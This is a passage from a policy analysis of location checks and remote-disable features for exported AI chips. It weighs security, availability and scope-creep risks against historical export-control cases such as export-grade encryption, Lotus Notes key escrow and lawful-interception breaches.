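In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, told MIT Technology Review that when he went through the technical questions privately with Nvidia's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they never put anything in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account and has not confirmed it since.

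Former congressional staffers remember Nvidia taking the opposite position. They told Semafor that in 2025 the company said its chips couldn't be located, that tracking them would take entirely new technology, and that even then the tracking would be easy to fool. Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026), which relays Semafor's report, adds that Nvidia's lobbyists warned committee staff about new security holes.

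All of this is recollection, and Foster has an interest in the matter because he is trying to pass a bill. But he is well placed to judge the technical part, since he is a former particle physicist who designed chips. He told Reuters in 2025 that Nvidia's products already contained much of the necessary technology, and independent experts Reuters consulted agreed.

Nvidia's own conduct is better evidence, and it makes it hard to argue that the basic function can't be built. In December 2025 the company told Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country a chip was in, but would not say whether that could prevent smuggling. A year later Huang told senators that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" the software "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

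The trade association could still be partly right. "Feasible" can mean that an engineer can make a cooperative chip report its rough location, which Nvidia has more or less shown. It can also mean that a law can rely on the result when the owner is a smuggler, for every manufacturer the law covers, in places with poor connections. No demonstration has shown that. Industry groups want the technology "validated at a global deployment scale" before Congress requires it. CAIS Action fairly complains that this is circular, since the same groups oppose the deployment that would validate it. Both sides would learn much more from a trial in two or three countries with a high risk of smuggling than from another exchange of letters.

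### The security objection

The objection that a location check would give attackers a new target covers several distinct worries, and they are not equally strong.

One risk is that a location check would add new code with access to a protected key. Avellar and Grunewald say that the manufacturer would have to give each chip a unique secret key, store it securely and add a limited interface through which the chip could answer landmark servers. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documentation, its processors already contain a suitable key. Reusing that key would save work, but a flaw could then do more harm. Customers rely on attestation for confidential computing, a mode that keeps their data encrypted even from the machine's owner. If a flaw in the location code let an attacker misuse the same key, the attacker might be able to pass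 off a compromised chip as trustworthy. A separate key used only for location would limit the damage.

Cloud companies already request signed attestations from Nvidia's chips every day, and CAIS Action says a location check would use the same authenticated channels. The landmark server sends the chip a number and gets a signature back. It cannot send the chip commands, so there is no inbound control for a thief to take over. IAPS says its proposal "would not allow any kind of invasive, unilateral monitoring" and would instead let owners make location claims that others can verify.

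The reply answers the charge that the check is designed to control the chip, but it leaves some risk of accident.

Any code that handles messages from outside can contain mistakes, and mistakes in firmware are worse than most because firmware has so much control over the chip. A small, separate program that can only sign a number would carry much less risk than a general addition to the firmware. The public proposals aren't detailed enough to show which a manufacturer would ship.

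The central record is a harder problem. The same chips run in American and allied government, military and infrastructure systems, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that attackers could obtain their locations. Keeping the records with companies does not remove this danger, because a manufacturer's list of every advanced chip it has sold would also attract attackers. The usual remedy for evasion is a central registry that ties each chip to a declared site. Both IAPS and Avellar and Grunewald recommend one, since a false location is harder to sustain when there is a true one to compare it with. A more complete registry would improve the check but also give a thief more to gain from stealing it. Storing only whether each chip passed, and deleting the timings and addresses, would limit the harm from a theft but leave investigators with less evidence.

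The Center's most serious warning is that attackers could use the mechanism to disable chips. Much of that warning concerned a part of the 2025 Senate bill that told officials to study ways of changing how smuggled chips work. Studying such a function doesn't put it in chips, and a timed location check doesn't include one. An attacker who found a serious enough flaw in the location code might still be able to crash the chip, as they might with a similar flaw in any other firmware.

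The Center also predicts extra components, higher power consumption and slower chips. That would be a good objection to some hardware designs, but it is a weak one to having a chip sign an occasional message, which IAPS thinks chips can probably do without new hardware.

### Where this leaves the six questions

Both answers depend on who starts the location check. Two designs could use the same signature and arithmetic but differ on this point. In one, the owner runs the software and sends the reply through a connection they have approved. In the other, the firmware answers any authorised landmark server by itself.

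| Question | The owner starts the check | The firmware answers by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Is it hidden? | No, if the documentation covers what the server records | Easier to hide, so the documentation matters more |
| Does it bypass the owner's protections? | No | Yes, if it gets around the owner's firewall or settings |
| Can it report, read or stop? | It reports | It reports |
| Who can trigger it? | The owner, perhaps at the request of BIS or the manufacturer | Whoever runs the landmark servers, and anyone who can give them orders |
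| Can the owner see or refuse it? | Yes, though refusal may have legal or commercial consequences | Perhaps only by disconnecting the chip |
| Does it open a path for others? | Some risk from new code and stored records | The same risks, plus a service that is always listening |

A location check that the owner starts is hard to call a backdoor under definitions that require secrecy or a way around protections. It does disclose information, and an owner may have good reasons to resent that. A design in which the chip answers checks on its own is closer to a backdoor, and it would meet Zdziarski's definition if the manufacturer added it without telling the owner.

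The owner has more control in practice than the second column of answers might suggest. A data-centre chip normally reaches the internet through its server, so the owner can usually log or block the traffic. But blocking it would stop the chip from responding, and IAPS wants regulators to treat a lack of response as suspicious.

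## What would a remote-disable feature do, and who could use it?

A remote-disable feature would stop a smuggler from using a chip. A location check can trace a smuggled chip to Shenzhen, but the chip would keep running there. As Infobae points out, the Chip Security Act would let officials learn where a chip had gone but not switch it off.

Engineers could build a remote-disable feature in four main ways: a shutdown command, an operating licence that expires, a geofence, or a cap on performance or networking. The most important difference between them is what the chip does when it receives no message. Smugglers can disconnect a chip deliberately, but honest owners also lose their connections, and licence issuers will sometimes make mistakes.

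The more ambitious versions are still only proposals. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) graded 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to working, using published research, not hardware tests. Off-switches built into the chip received the second-lowest of four grades, for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype.

### A shutdown command

Most people probably picture this design when they hear "kill switch". A simple version would take four steps.

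1. The manufacturer, or an agency with its own key, writes an order that names a particular chip and signs it.
2. The order reaches the chip over the internet, through the server that houses it.
3. The chip's firmware verifies the signature and checks that the order is meant for this chip.
4. The firmware stops accepting work. It also records the order in permanent memory, because otherwise the owner could undo it by restarting the chip.

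A running chip keeps working if the network or the issuer of disable orders fails. A chip that has already been disabled needs a second signed order to release it, and nobody can send one if the issuer has closed down or lost its signing key. The owner can appeal only to whoever signed the first order, unless a law or contract provides another route.

Smugglers can defeat the command by keeping the chip off the internet. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose a different design because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. The command would work best on honest owners who keep their chips online, even though it isn't aimed at them.

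### An expiring operating licence

Petrie proposes a chip that stops working unless it keeps receiving permission, much as some trains stop if the driver lets go of a handle. Thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, would be spread throughout the chip. Each would control an essential function, such as addition or routing data.

1. When the power comes on, the block's usage allowance is zero.
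2. The block generates a random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to the party that issues licences.
3. The issuer signs a licence for that number and returns it.
4. The block verifies the signature and adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation uses up some of the allowance. When it reaches zero, the block halts the part of the chip it controls.

The random number stops an owner from using the same licence twice. The issuer keeps the private key that signs licences, while the chip holds only a public key that can verify them, so taking the chip apart would not reveal the signing key. Petrie calculates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an Nvidia H100's area. To run the chip without a licence, someone would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

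*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser version called offline licensing. A meter in the chip tracks operations, energy, elapsed time or some other measure of use. When the licensed amount runs out, the chip shuts down or runs at reduced capacity until its operator loads another licence. Intel's On Demand service already does something similar for commercial reasons, requiring customers to buy licences to unlock certain functions of a processor.

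If the network fails, a licensed chip runs until its allowance is gone. Petrie therefore suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. If the issuer is unavailable for longer than a licence lasts, the chips stop. In the worst case Petrie considers, an attacker permanently disables the chips by destroying every copy of the signing key.

Neither paper describes an appeal process. Petrie treats who should get a licence as out of scope, and O'Gara and colleagues call issuing licences primarily a matter of policy. That is reasonable for engineering papers, but a government that adopted either design would need an appeal process before the first licences ran out.

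### A geofence

A geofence makes the chip's operation depend on the result of a location check.

1. The landmark servers run an ordinary check, which shows the area that the chip could be in.
2. If the whole area lies within permitted territory, the servers' operator sends the chip a short licence.
3. If it doesn't, no licence arrives, and the chip stops or slows down when the old one expires.

Ansari's survey includes one such proposal, "region locking", which disables a chip if nobody can verify its location. The key belongs to whoever runs the landmark servers, or to a separate issuer that relies on the servers' results.

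A geofence can fail in every way that a licence or a location check can. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements cannot rule it out. If the check only reports, that assumption leads to an inquiry, but a geofence would shut off the chips of an honest owner with a slow connection. O'Gara and colleagues list such false alarms among the unsolved problems. An attacker could also shut off chips by flooding the landmark servers with traffic, so that the chips could no longer prove their location.

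The owner might be able to prove the chip's location another way, such as through an inspection, but that helps only if someone has the authority to override the timing result. A geofence based on internet timing could not work in an air-gapped data centre.

### A cap on performance or networking

A cap leaves the chip running but limits how fast it can calculate or exchange data with other chips. Networking limits are attractive because chips training a leading model exchange data constantly. One proposal, which Ansari traces to a BIS request for comment, would work roughly as follows.

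1. The manufacturer or a regulator approves a group of chips, called a pod.
2. Chips in the same pod recognise one another and communicate at full speed.
3. Any link to a chip outside the pod carries less than one gigabyte a second.

A cap fixed before sale needs no further messages, so it stays the same if the network or the manufacturer fails. This makes it closer to a product specification than to a remote-disable feature. But if the owner wants to replace a broken chip, someone has to use a key to approve the new chip before it can join the pod, so the owner depends on whoever holds that key. A cap that tightens when a licence lapses works like an expiring licence with a milder penalty.

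Ansari rates chip-level networking limits as speculative. Nobody has published a limit that would prevent the training of leading models while allowing ordinary scientific computing. Developers are getting better at training over slow connections, and startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents. Those models are small by current standards, but a networking cap becomes less useful as the method improves.

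### Foster's planned bill

Of the four designs, the operating licence is the closest to becoming a legislative proposal. Foster's original plan was to track exported chips and to stop them from starting up if they were "not properly licensed under export controls", according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025). Reuters described the second part as technically harder. The Chip Security Act would require only the tracking.

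In November 2026, Foster said he would return to licences. Newsroom America reports that he intends to introduce a stricter bill in the new year. The bill would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, and the licence would have to pass a check before the chip could connect.

Foster has not said in these reports who would issue the licences, whether they would expire, or what the chip would connect to. If the check happened only once, when the first owner installed the chip, it would not stop the chip from working after a later resale to China. If it happened at every start, a smuggled chip might keep running until someone restarted it. Only a licence that expires during use would reliably stop a chip that was already running.

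The bill would also take years to have much effect if it required new circuits. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to reach users. Petrie has proposed a firmware version that could be deployed sooner, but concedes that a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat it by exploiting a single weak point. Smugglers who already have chips would also have good reason to refuse the update.

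### A hospital loses its licence by mistake

Suppose a hospital lawfully buys 64 AI chips to analyse scans and receives a 90-day operating licence. It applies for a renewal on day 75. The issuer confuses the hospital with a similarly named company that is under investigation, and refuses to renew the licence. The chips can't distinguish the hospital from a smuggler, because in both cases no valid licence arrives.

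Even the expiry date depends on the design. If the meter counts elapsed time, the licence runs out on day 90. If it counts operations, and the issuer allowed enough for 90 days of continuous use, the licence will last 180 days on a cluster that is busy half the time. The allowance in Petrie's security blocks resets to zero whenever the power goes off, so a power cut on day 80 would stop the hospital's cluster immediately.

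When the allowance runs out, a strict design stops all 64 chips, and doctors have to read the scans without them or send the work elsewhere.

Ansari describes a milder design, a RAND version of offline licensing that slows an unlicensed chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance. If the hospital's cluster previously analysed one scan a minute, it would now take 100 minutes per scan and finish about 14 a day. The hospital could retrieve its files and deal with a few urgent cases, but for most patients the slowdown would be little better than a complete stop.

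The chips could also keep running if the designer added a 30-day grace period at full speed, with warnings, or if the issuer had to extend the old licence until it had heard an appeal. With a shutdown command instead of a licence, the chips would keep running by default, and the mistake would do harm only if it led someone to sign a shutdown order.

Anything that gives the hospital more time also gives smugglers more time. With a 90-day licence and a 30-day grace period, a chip diverted just after renewal could run in China for nearly four months. With licences of only a few days, the smuggled chip would stop within the week, but so would the hospital's chips if it could not renew. An independent body could help the hospital without helping smugglers by issuing an emergency licence only after someone had visited the site and counted the chips. A hospital could easily allow that inspection,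 but a shell company could not pass it if its chips were in another country.

Once the issuer corrects its error, the chips can accept a new licence and resume work. But Ansari describes chips that would permanently disable themselves by blowing microscopic fuses if they detected physical tampering. If an expired licence triggered the same response, a clerical mistake would permanently disable the whole cluster.

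### How a feature that reads nothing can compromise security

Availability is one of the three aims that security engineers usually give their field. The others are confidentiality, which means keeping information from people who aren't entitled to it, and integrity, which means preventing unauthorized changes to data or programs. In the example, the hospital lost availability even though nobody read or altered its scans. A criminal who floods a website with traffic also attacks availability.

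Petrie accepts this standard. The paper requires that attackers be unable to use the security blocks to steal data, manipulate computations or block legitimate use, which covers all three aims.

An off-switch could also threaten integrity if the chip kept running with only some of its logic disabled. A hospital can plan for a shutdown but might not notice wrong results. The security blocks work by withholding small, essential parts of the chip's logic, and Petrie notes that a fault in any part makes the overall computation faulty. If some blocks ran out of allowance before others, the chip would have to halt before it produced a wrong result.

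### Nvidia's single-point-of-failure argument

NVIDIA argues that kill switches and built-in backdoors "create single points of failure". It says good security uses several layers of protection so that one flaw cannot shut down a whole system. It compares a chip with a kill switch to a car whose dealership keeps a remote control for the parking brake, and notes that its GPUs are used in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems.

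An export rule would need to cover less equipment than the examples suggest. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced in 2023. A rule could cover only those chips and exclude the processor inside a scanner, though it would still cover the hospital's cluster.

Nvidia's description of a kill switch as a "gift to hackers" best fits a shutdown command, since anyone who stole the signing key could stop every connected chip that accepted commands signed with it. If chips instead need an operating licence to run, someone who stole the licensing key could issue unlimited licences and keep them running. To stop these chips, an attacker would have to destroy the key or prevent the issuer from issuing new licences until the existing ones expired, which is harder. However, a government with authority over the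 issuer could tell it not to renew them.

Petrie's thousands of security blocks make the lock hard to break, because an attacker has to defeat so many of them, but they don't solve this problem because they all need licences from the same source. The public key is also part of the circuit, so the manufacturer couldn't replace it in chips it had already sold. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches to limit the damage from a theft.

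#### Splitting the key

Supporters of off-switches reply that no single party has to hold the key. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to cooperate to sign a licence. This protects against theft of the key, but its effect on reliability depends on how many parties must agree.

Suppose five parties hold keys, and each is unable or unwilling to sign 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others. If all five must sign, a renewal fails with probability 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 4.9 per cent. Any one of them can stop the chips by refusing to sign, so the scheme has five points of failure instead of one. If any three signatures are enough, a thief would still need three keys, but a renewal fails only when at least three parties fail to sign, which happens about once in 100,000 attempts.

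The calculation depends on the parties being independent, but five American companies would probably all obey the same American court order. Signatories in different countries would be harder to coerce together, but Ansari found no prototype of such a system for AI training and no agreement on what should happen when a signatory doesn't respond. Ansari thinks the main objection to remote disabling is political. Many states won't accept another country's power to switch off their computers, and proposals to share that power still lack detail.

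#### Letting licences expire slowly

A long licence gives the issuer time to repair a broken server, restore a key from a backup or correct an error before the licence expires. If renewal dates are staggered, an outage also affects only some chips at first. These measures work well against accidents but are much less effective if the issuer deliberately refuses to renew, because the owner has advance warning but cannot keep the licence from expiring.

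#### What the manufacturer can already do

The best reply to Nvidia is that its customers already depend on a single company's key. Ansari notes that the H100 starts only with signed firmware. O'Gara and colleagues consider this kind of check an extreme version of the same restriction, because a chip without authentic firmware doesn't start at all.

Nvidia could therefore sign an update that made a chip stop working after a certain date or shut down on command. Nothing in these papers suggests that it has done so, and Nvidia denies that its chips contain a kill switch. But Nvidia has this capability because it controls the firmware, and anyone who stole the signing key or could compel Nvidia to use it would have the capability too.

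The existing power is still weaker than an operating licence would be. Data-centre operators normally decide when to install new firmware, so they can test an update or refuse it, although refusing for long may leave security flaws unrepaired. If Nvidia closed tomorrow, its chips would keep running on their current firmware, whereas chips with an expiring licence would stop unless someone else could renew it. Nvidia is wrong to imply that owners don't already depend on a single point of trust, but it is right that a licence would make them depend on it far more often.

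### Tractors in Ukraine and chipmaking machines in Taiwan

Manufacturers of other expensive machines reportedly have similar powers already. In May 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had taken farm machinery worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in Melitopol, an occupied city in southern Ukraine. Some of the harvesters reached Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked them remotely. CNN's source, an unnamed local businessman, thought the thieves were looking for a way around the lock and could at least sell the machines for parts.

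This resembles Nvidia's example of a car with a remote-controlled parking brake, except that the dealer still owned the machines, so the lock protected their owner. A remote-disable feature used to enforce export controls on AI chips might also have to work against someone who had paid for the chips, perhaps without knowing that they were smuggled.

The second case involves ASML, the Dutch company that makes the world's most advanced chipmaking machines. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML could remotely disable the machines it had supplied to TSMC, Taiwan's largest chip manufacturer, if China invaded the island. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and there is no public record of anyone using the feature. The machines also need frequent maintenance from ASML, so an invader could not expect to run them for long even if ASML left them enabled.

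If the report is right, a major company runs its business on machines that its supplier can switch off. That doesn't mean buyers are happy with the arrangement, since no other company sells equivalent machines. TSMC might also want ASML to use the switch during an invasion, whereas the hospital in the example would never want its licence to lapse.

### The six questions

The table applies the six questions to the four designs, assuming that the manufacturer has documented the feature and that the cap is fixed before sale.

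| Question | Shutdown command | Expiring licence | Geofence | Fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it hidden? | No, but it would be easy to hide | No, and renewals make it hard to hide | No, and regular checks make it hard to hide | No, it is part of the specification |
| Does it bypass the owner's protections? | Yes, if the firmware obeys it against the owner's settings | It needs no way in, but overrides the owner's decision to keep the chip running | The same as a licence, plus any bypass in the location check | No |
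| Can it report, read or stop? | It stops | It stops or slows | It reports, then stops or slows | It limits speed from the start |
| Who can trigger it? | Whoever holds the key or can compel its use | The issuer, by doing nothing, and anyone who can keep licences from arriving | The operator of the landmark servers, and whoever sets the permitted area | Nobody after the sale |
| Can the owner see or refuse it? | Perhaps only by keeping the chip offline | The owner can see the expiry date but cannot refuse and keep running | The owner can see the rule but may not be able to contest a measurement | The owner can choose another product |
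| Does it open a path for others? | A stolen key can stop connected chips | A stolen key can unlock chips, and a destroyed key can stop them | The same as a licence, plus attacks on the landmark servers | Very little |

A shutdown command is the easiest of these to turn into a backdoor in the ordinary sense, because it can go unused for years without affecting the chip. An owner who had never read about it would have no reason to suspect it until the chip stopped working. An expiring licence gives the issuer more control than a command would, but it is a poor way to control someone's chips secretly because every renewal reveals it to the owner.

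## Does a lawful purpose keep a feature from being a backdoor?

A lawful purpose does not determine whether an export-control feature harms people. Supporters of these features can argue that enforcing a public law differs in kind from spying, so a location check resembles a customs inspection and "backdoor" should describe only what criminals and intelligence agencies do. But governments restricted exports of other technology long before AI chips, and the resulting features also had a lawful purpose. Some gave owners little trouble, while others exposed people to attack for years, including people the rules were never meant to affect.

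### Navigation receivers and machine tools

Missiles can steer by satellite navigation, so governments restrict exports of receivers that would work in one. According to *U.S. Export Controls on GPS/GNSS Equipment*, a Commerce Department presentation (Kim, 2022), the United States applies missile controls to a civilian receiver designed for aircraft if it can provide navigation information at more than 600 metres per second, over twice the speed of an airliner. The presentation gives no altitude threshold.

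Some receivers have a tighter limit. *COCOM GPS Tracking Limits*, a page by Raveon, which sells GPS trackers, describes a Trimble receiver that stops giving positions above 1,000 knots (about 514 metres per second) or 18,000 metres and keeps resetting until it is back within both limits. Raveon says the Commerce Department requires such limits in every exportable GPS product, but Kim describes a milder rule, a threshold above which exporters face stricter licensing.

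The limit inconveniences some innocent users, such as anyone tracking a research balloon that climbs above 18,000 metres. But it is hard to see how anyone could turn it against the receiver's owner, because the receiver just compares its own speed and height with fixed numbers. It can do this without reporting to anyone, taking commands from outside or storing a key worth stealing.

Machine tools, which cut metal into precise shapes, are a harder case. The best of them can make parts for missiles and nuclear weapons. *For Users of Machine Tools made in Japan* (2024), a notice from the Japanese builders' association JMTBA, warns that some machines contain a relocation detector. If someone moves the machine or shakes it too hard, the detector stops the machine from working. The association tells users to contact the supplier before any move, even one to escape a natural disaster.

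The Japanese manufacturer DMG MORI fits a GPS-based device to every machine it makes, according to its *Export Control*. Before a machine can start, authorised staff register its intended location, and an employee visits the site to confirm that the coordinates match. A machine moved without permission will not start. Mazak, a competitor, uses a passcode that changes with each move, according to IndustryWeek's *Yamazaki Initiative Supports Social Responsibility, Export Compliance*. The president of Mazak's American company admitted that some customers might be reluctant to buy machines with relocation detectors.

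These locks are similar to the geofence that some people propose for AI chips, and they do threaten availability. A factory that moved its machines to escape a flood might have to wait for the manufacturer before it could use them. But as the manufacturers describe the locks, only movement triggers them, so someone who broke into the manufacturer's network couldn't send a command to stop the machines. A machine that isn't moved also keeps running if the manufacturer goes out of business, unlike a chip with an expiring licence.

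### Encryption that export rules kept weak

In the 1990s the United States regulated strong encryption as a munition. The rules generally barred exports of software with encryption keys longer than 40 bits, as Kaufman (1996), a developer of the office program Lotus Notes, explained in *Re: Lotus Notes*. But RSA keys could be up to 512 bits. They have to be longer because an attacker breaks one by factoring a large number, which is much quicker than trying every possible key.

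Engineers therefore built weak "export-grade" options into TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, and its predecessor. The Commerce Department loosened the rules in 2000, according to *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, slides by the cryptographer Nadia Heninger. The weak options stayed in the software after the rules changed.

Few specialists worried about them, for reasons the cryptographer Matthew Green recalls in his post *Attack of the week* (2015). Browsers and servers were supposed to choose strong encryption whenever both supported it, almost no servers were thought to still offer weak encryption, and breaking a 512-bit key for every connection seemed like too much work.

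In March 2015 researchers announced FREAK, an attack that let someone between a vulnerable browser and a server force both to use export-grade encryption. Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) at the University of Michigan scanned the internet for servers that still accepted this encryption.

| Servers accepting export-grade RSA | 3 March 2015 | About a week later |
|---|---|---|
| All secure web servers | 26.3% | 11.8% |
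| Servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| Servers at the million most popular sites | 9.6% | 8.5% |

The vulnerable browsers included Internet Explorer, Safari and Chrome on Android phones. On 10 March, popular sites that still accepted the weak keys included those of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the University of Michigan. These sites were exposed because of a rule meant to keep strong encryption from foreigners, which officials had relaxed 15 years earlier.

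Logjam followed in May 2015. It exploited a flaw in TLS that let an attacker force a connection down to 512-bit Diffie-Hellman, another method by which two computers agree on a secret key. *Imperfect forward secrecy*, the paper that announced the attack, found that 8.4 per cent of the million most popular sites were vulnerable and that 82 per cent of the vulnerable servers used the same set of public numbers. An attacker could spend a week on calculations for that set and then break individual connections in about a minute each. The old reassurance depended on every connection requiring heavy computation to break, but here an attacker had to do most of the computation only once.

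These scans counted exposed servers and did not measure how many people were attacked. Even so, David Adrian concluded in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* that export rules had weakened protocols enough to directly harm users of modern encryption. He later told Threatpost that about 1 per cent of servers still supported export-grade Diffie-Hellman.

### The 24 bits in Lotus Notes

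Lotus sold stronger encryption abroad without making it harder for the US government to break. The international edition of Lotus Notes gave each confidential document a random 64-bit key, encrypted 24 of those bits with a public key the government supplied, and attached the result to the document. Cordian (1998) quotes Lotus's product text, in which Lotus named the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, as the holder of the matching private key.

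The NSA could recover the 24 bits and search for the other 40, while anyone else had to search for all 64. Each unknown bit doubles the number of possible keys, so the difference in work was:

2⁶⁴ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2²⁴ = 16,777,216

A computer that tried a billion keys a second would need at most about 18 minutes to find 40 unknown bits, but up to 585 years to find 64.

A user could not simply strip the 24 bits from a message. Kaufman described how the recipient's copy of Notes could check for the bits and leave the document encrypted if they were missing or wrong.

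Whether this harmed foreign customers depends on what they would have had otherwise. They got less protection than American customers, who had the full 64 bits against everyone, but more than ordinary 40-bit export software offered, which criminals could attack as easily as the NSA could. *One example of a crypto backdoor*, a later blog post, points out that an attacker without the NSA's private key gained nothing from the scheme.

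Anyone who stole that one private key could have reduced the protection to 40 bits for every confidential document encrypted with the international edition, including documents copied years before the theft. None of these accounts reports such a theft.

Lotus disclosed all of this publicly. Ray Ozzie, who led the program's development, presented the scheme at a security conference on 17 January 1996, according to the company's announcement, *Ozzie Outlines New Feature At RSA Data Security Conference*. Within days, a newsletter on internet legislation wrote that Lotus had built in "a back door for the Administration" (quoted in Edwards, 1996, *Lotus key breaking?*).

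The case of Lotus Notes makes it hard to separate export enforcement from spying. In an explanation that Kaufman posted, Lotus said the government was using the export rules to defend "its ability to spy" and that Lotus opposed those rules. The rule was meant to let the government read foreign communications, so a company that complied with it was also helping an intelligence agency.

### Wiretap systems in other hands

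Telephone companies maintain systems that let the police listen to a suspect's calls, normally with a court's permission. The purpose is lawful, and the law often requires the company to provide this access.

In 2004 and 2005 someone tapped more than 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's network in Greece. The intruders' software exploited the telephone exchange's lawful-interception function, according to Diomidis Spinellis, who wrote IEEE Spectrum's *The Athens Affair* (2007) with Vassilis Prevelakis. The article lists the prime minister, his defence and foreign ministers, senior military officers, activists and journalists among the targets.

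Vodafone discovered the taps after asking its equipment supplier, Ericsson, about undelivered text messages. Vodafone then erased crucial log data and destroyed visitor records at one exchange, according to The Register (2007), and Greek regulators fined it €76 million. Blaze wrote in *Debugging the Greek cellphone scandal* (2007) that nobody had found the culprit. Spinellis summarises Blaze's view as being that interception functions inside a network become inviting targets for abuse.

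The hacks by Salt Typhoon, a group that American officials link to China, are a larger case but weaker evidence on this point. In November 2024 the FBI and CISA confirmed that Chinese hackers had broken into several telephone companies and stolen customers' call records and the private communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. The hackers had also copied information that American police had requested under court orders.

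Salt Typhoon breached at least nine American telephone and broadband companies, including Verizon and AT&T, and targeted Donald Trump's phone while he was a presidential candidate (Gallagher 2026, *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack*). By September 2025, the FBI had counted victims in more than 80 countries (ITPro, *Salt Typhoon attack on US congressional email system*).

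None of this establishes that the hackers entered through the wiretap systems. The court-ordered requests at first led investigators to suspect that the hackers were interested in American surveillance of foreign agents, but officials later told reporters that their aims were probably broader, according to SecurityWeek. In Athens, intruders used the lawful wiretapping function itself to tap phones, whereas the public evidence on Salt Typhoon shows only that spies will take records of lawful surveillance, among other things, from a network.

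The government's own copies are vulnerable too. In February 2026 the FBI noticed an intrusion into a system that holds the results of court-authorised surveillance. The data included personal details of people under investigation and records of calls and internet activity, though not their content. Jim Thomas (2026) reports in *FBI Warns Congress* that the intruders got in through an outside vendor and that officials suspect China. Reid, Lyngaas and colleagues (2026), in *FBI investigating ‘suspicious’ cyber activities on critical surveillance network*, found no clear link to Salt Typhoon. A central register of AI chips would be less sensitive than a list of people under surveillance, but the agency or manufacturer holding it would have the same problem keeping it secure.

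### Why some features did more harm

The cases differ in whether the feature weakened a protection, how narrow its function was, and what else someone could do with it.

| Feature | Protection it weakened | What it could do | Other possible uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on a navigation receiver | None | Withhold positions above a fixed speed or height | Almost none |
| Relocation lock on a machine tool | Availability, after a move | Keep a moved machine from starting | The manufacturer could withhold the code over an unrelated dispute |
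| Export-grade encryption | Confidentiality and integrity | Weaken any connection that accepted it | Anyone able to break the key could read or alter the traffic |
| Lotus Notes, international edition | Confidentiality, against whoever held the private key | Cut the search for a document's key to 40 bits | A thief with the private key could do the same |
| Lawful-interception system | Confidentiality of calls | Copy a chosen customer's calls | Tapping without a court order |

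A feature can be narrow because of how it works or because a rule limits who may use it. The speed limit in a navigation receiver can only stop the receiver from working above a set speed, no matter who controls it. A wiretap system is narrow only because staff are supposed to get a court order before using it. The equipment works just as well without one, and in Athens intruders used it that way to tap phones.

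By this measure, a location check that can only sign a random number is fairly close to the navigation receiver. An operating licence is closer to the wiretap system, because only a rule outside the chip limits the reasons for refusing one.

An export-control feature may also end up in products sold at home, as export-grade encryption did. Engineers wrote the weak encryption options for foreign customers, but American browsers and servers included them too. A manufacturer would probably find it simpler to put the same location code in all its chips than to maintain separate firmware for exports. Any flaw in that code would then affect American data centres as well.

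### How a location check could grow

A narrow feature may be expanded later. The worry that a location check would lead to broader monitoring has some basis, because researchers have openly proposed several of the later steps.

Avellar and Grunewald divide checks on exported chips into those that establish where a chip is, who is using it, and whether the use is prohibited. They add that such methods could help monitor future international agreements on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends that governments start tracking AI chips closely now, at home and abroad, and require large computing companies to report where their data centres are. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) goes further, proposing to track every high-end AI chip through export licences, confirm with tamper-evident cameras that the chips remain in their data centres, and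 verify the disposal of old ones.

These are proposals from researchers, not American policy. There may be good reasons for them, since an international agreement to limit dangerous AI development would need a way to verify compliance. But a buyer who agreed to a location check to prevent smuggling has not agreed to all of these proposals.

A location check could expand in four ways, and they need different changes.

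- Officials could extend the checks from exported chips to every chip. If the manufacturer used the same firmware everywhere, this would need no new code.
- They could run the checks more often and keep the results for longer. That would need changes only to the servers and the database.
- They could ask who was using a chip and for what. A cloud company might supply this from its customer records, or the manufacturer could add code that measured the chip's activity.
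- They could make the chip stop after a failed check. This would turn the location check into a geofence, and the firmware would need a new function to enforce it.

The Chip Security Act as introduced already included provisions on later "enhanced" mechanisms, so expansion could be considered without a new political campaign.

### What could hold the scope in place

Technical limits work best at preventing new functions from being added to the chip. The manufacturer could build the location check as a small fixed circuit that has its own key and can only sign a challenge. Nobody could later expand that circuit or repair a flaw in it. A small firmware program would be easier to repair, but also easier to expand.

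Even if the location circuit were fixed, the manufacturer could still add a shutdown function elsewhere in the firmware, so the owner would also need some control over updates. One option is to let independent laboratories inspect each version and to publish a permanent list of every version the manufacturer signs. If chips accepted only versions on that list, the manufacturer could not secretly send one customer different firmware. The owner should also be able to refuse new functions and still receive security repairs, so the manufacturer would have to ship the two separately.

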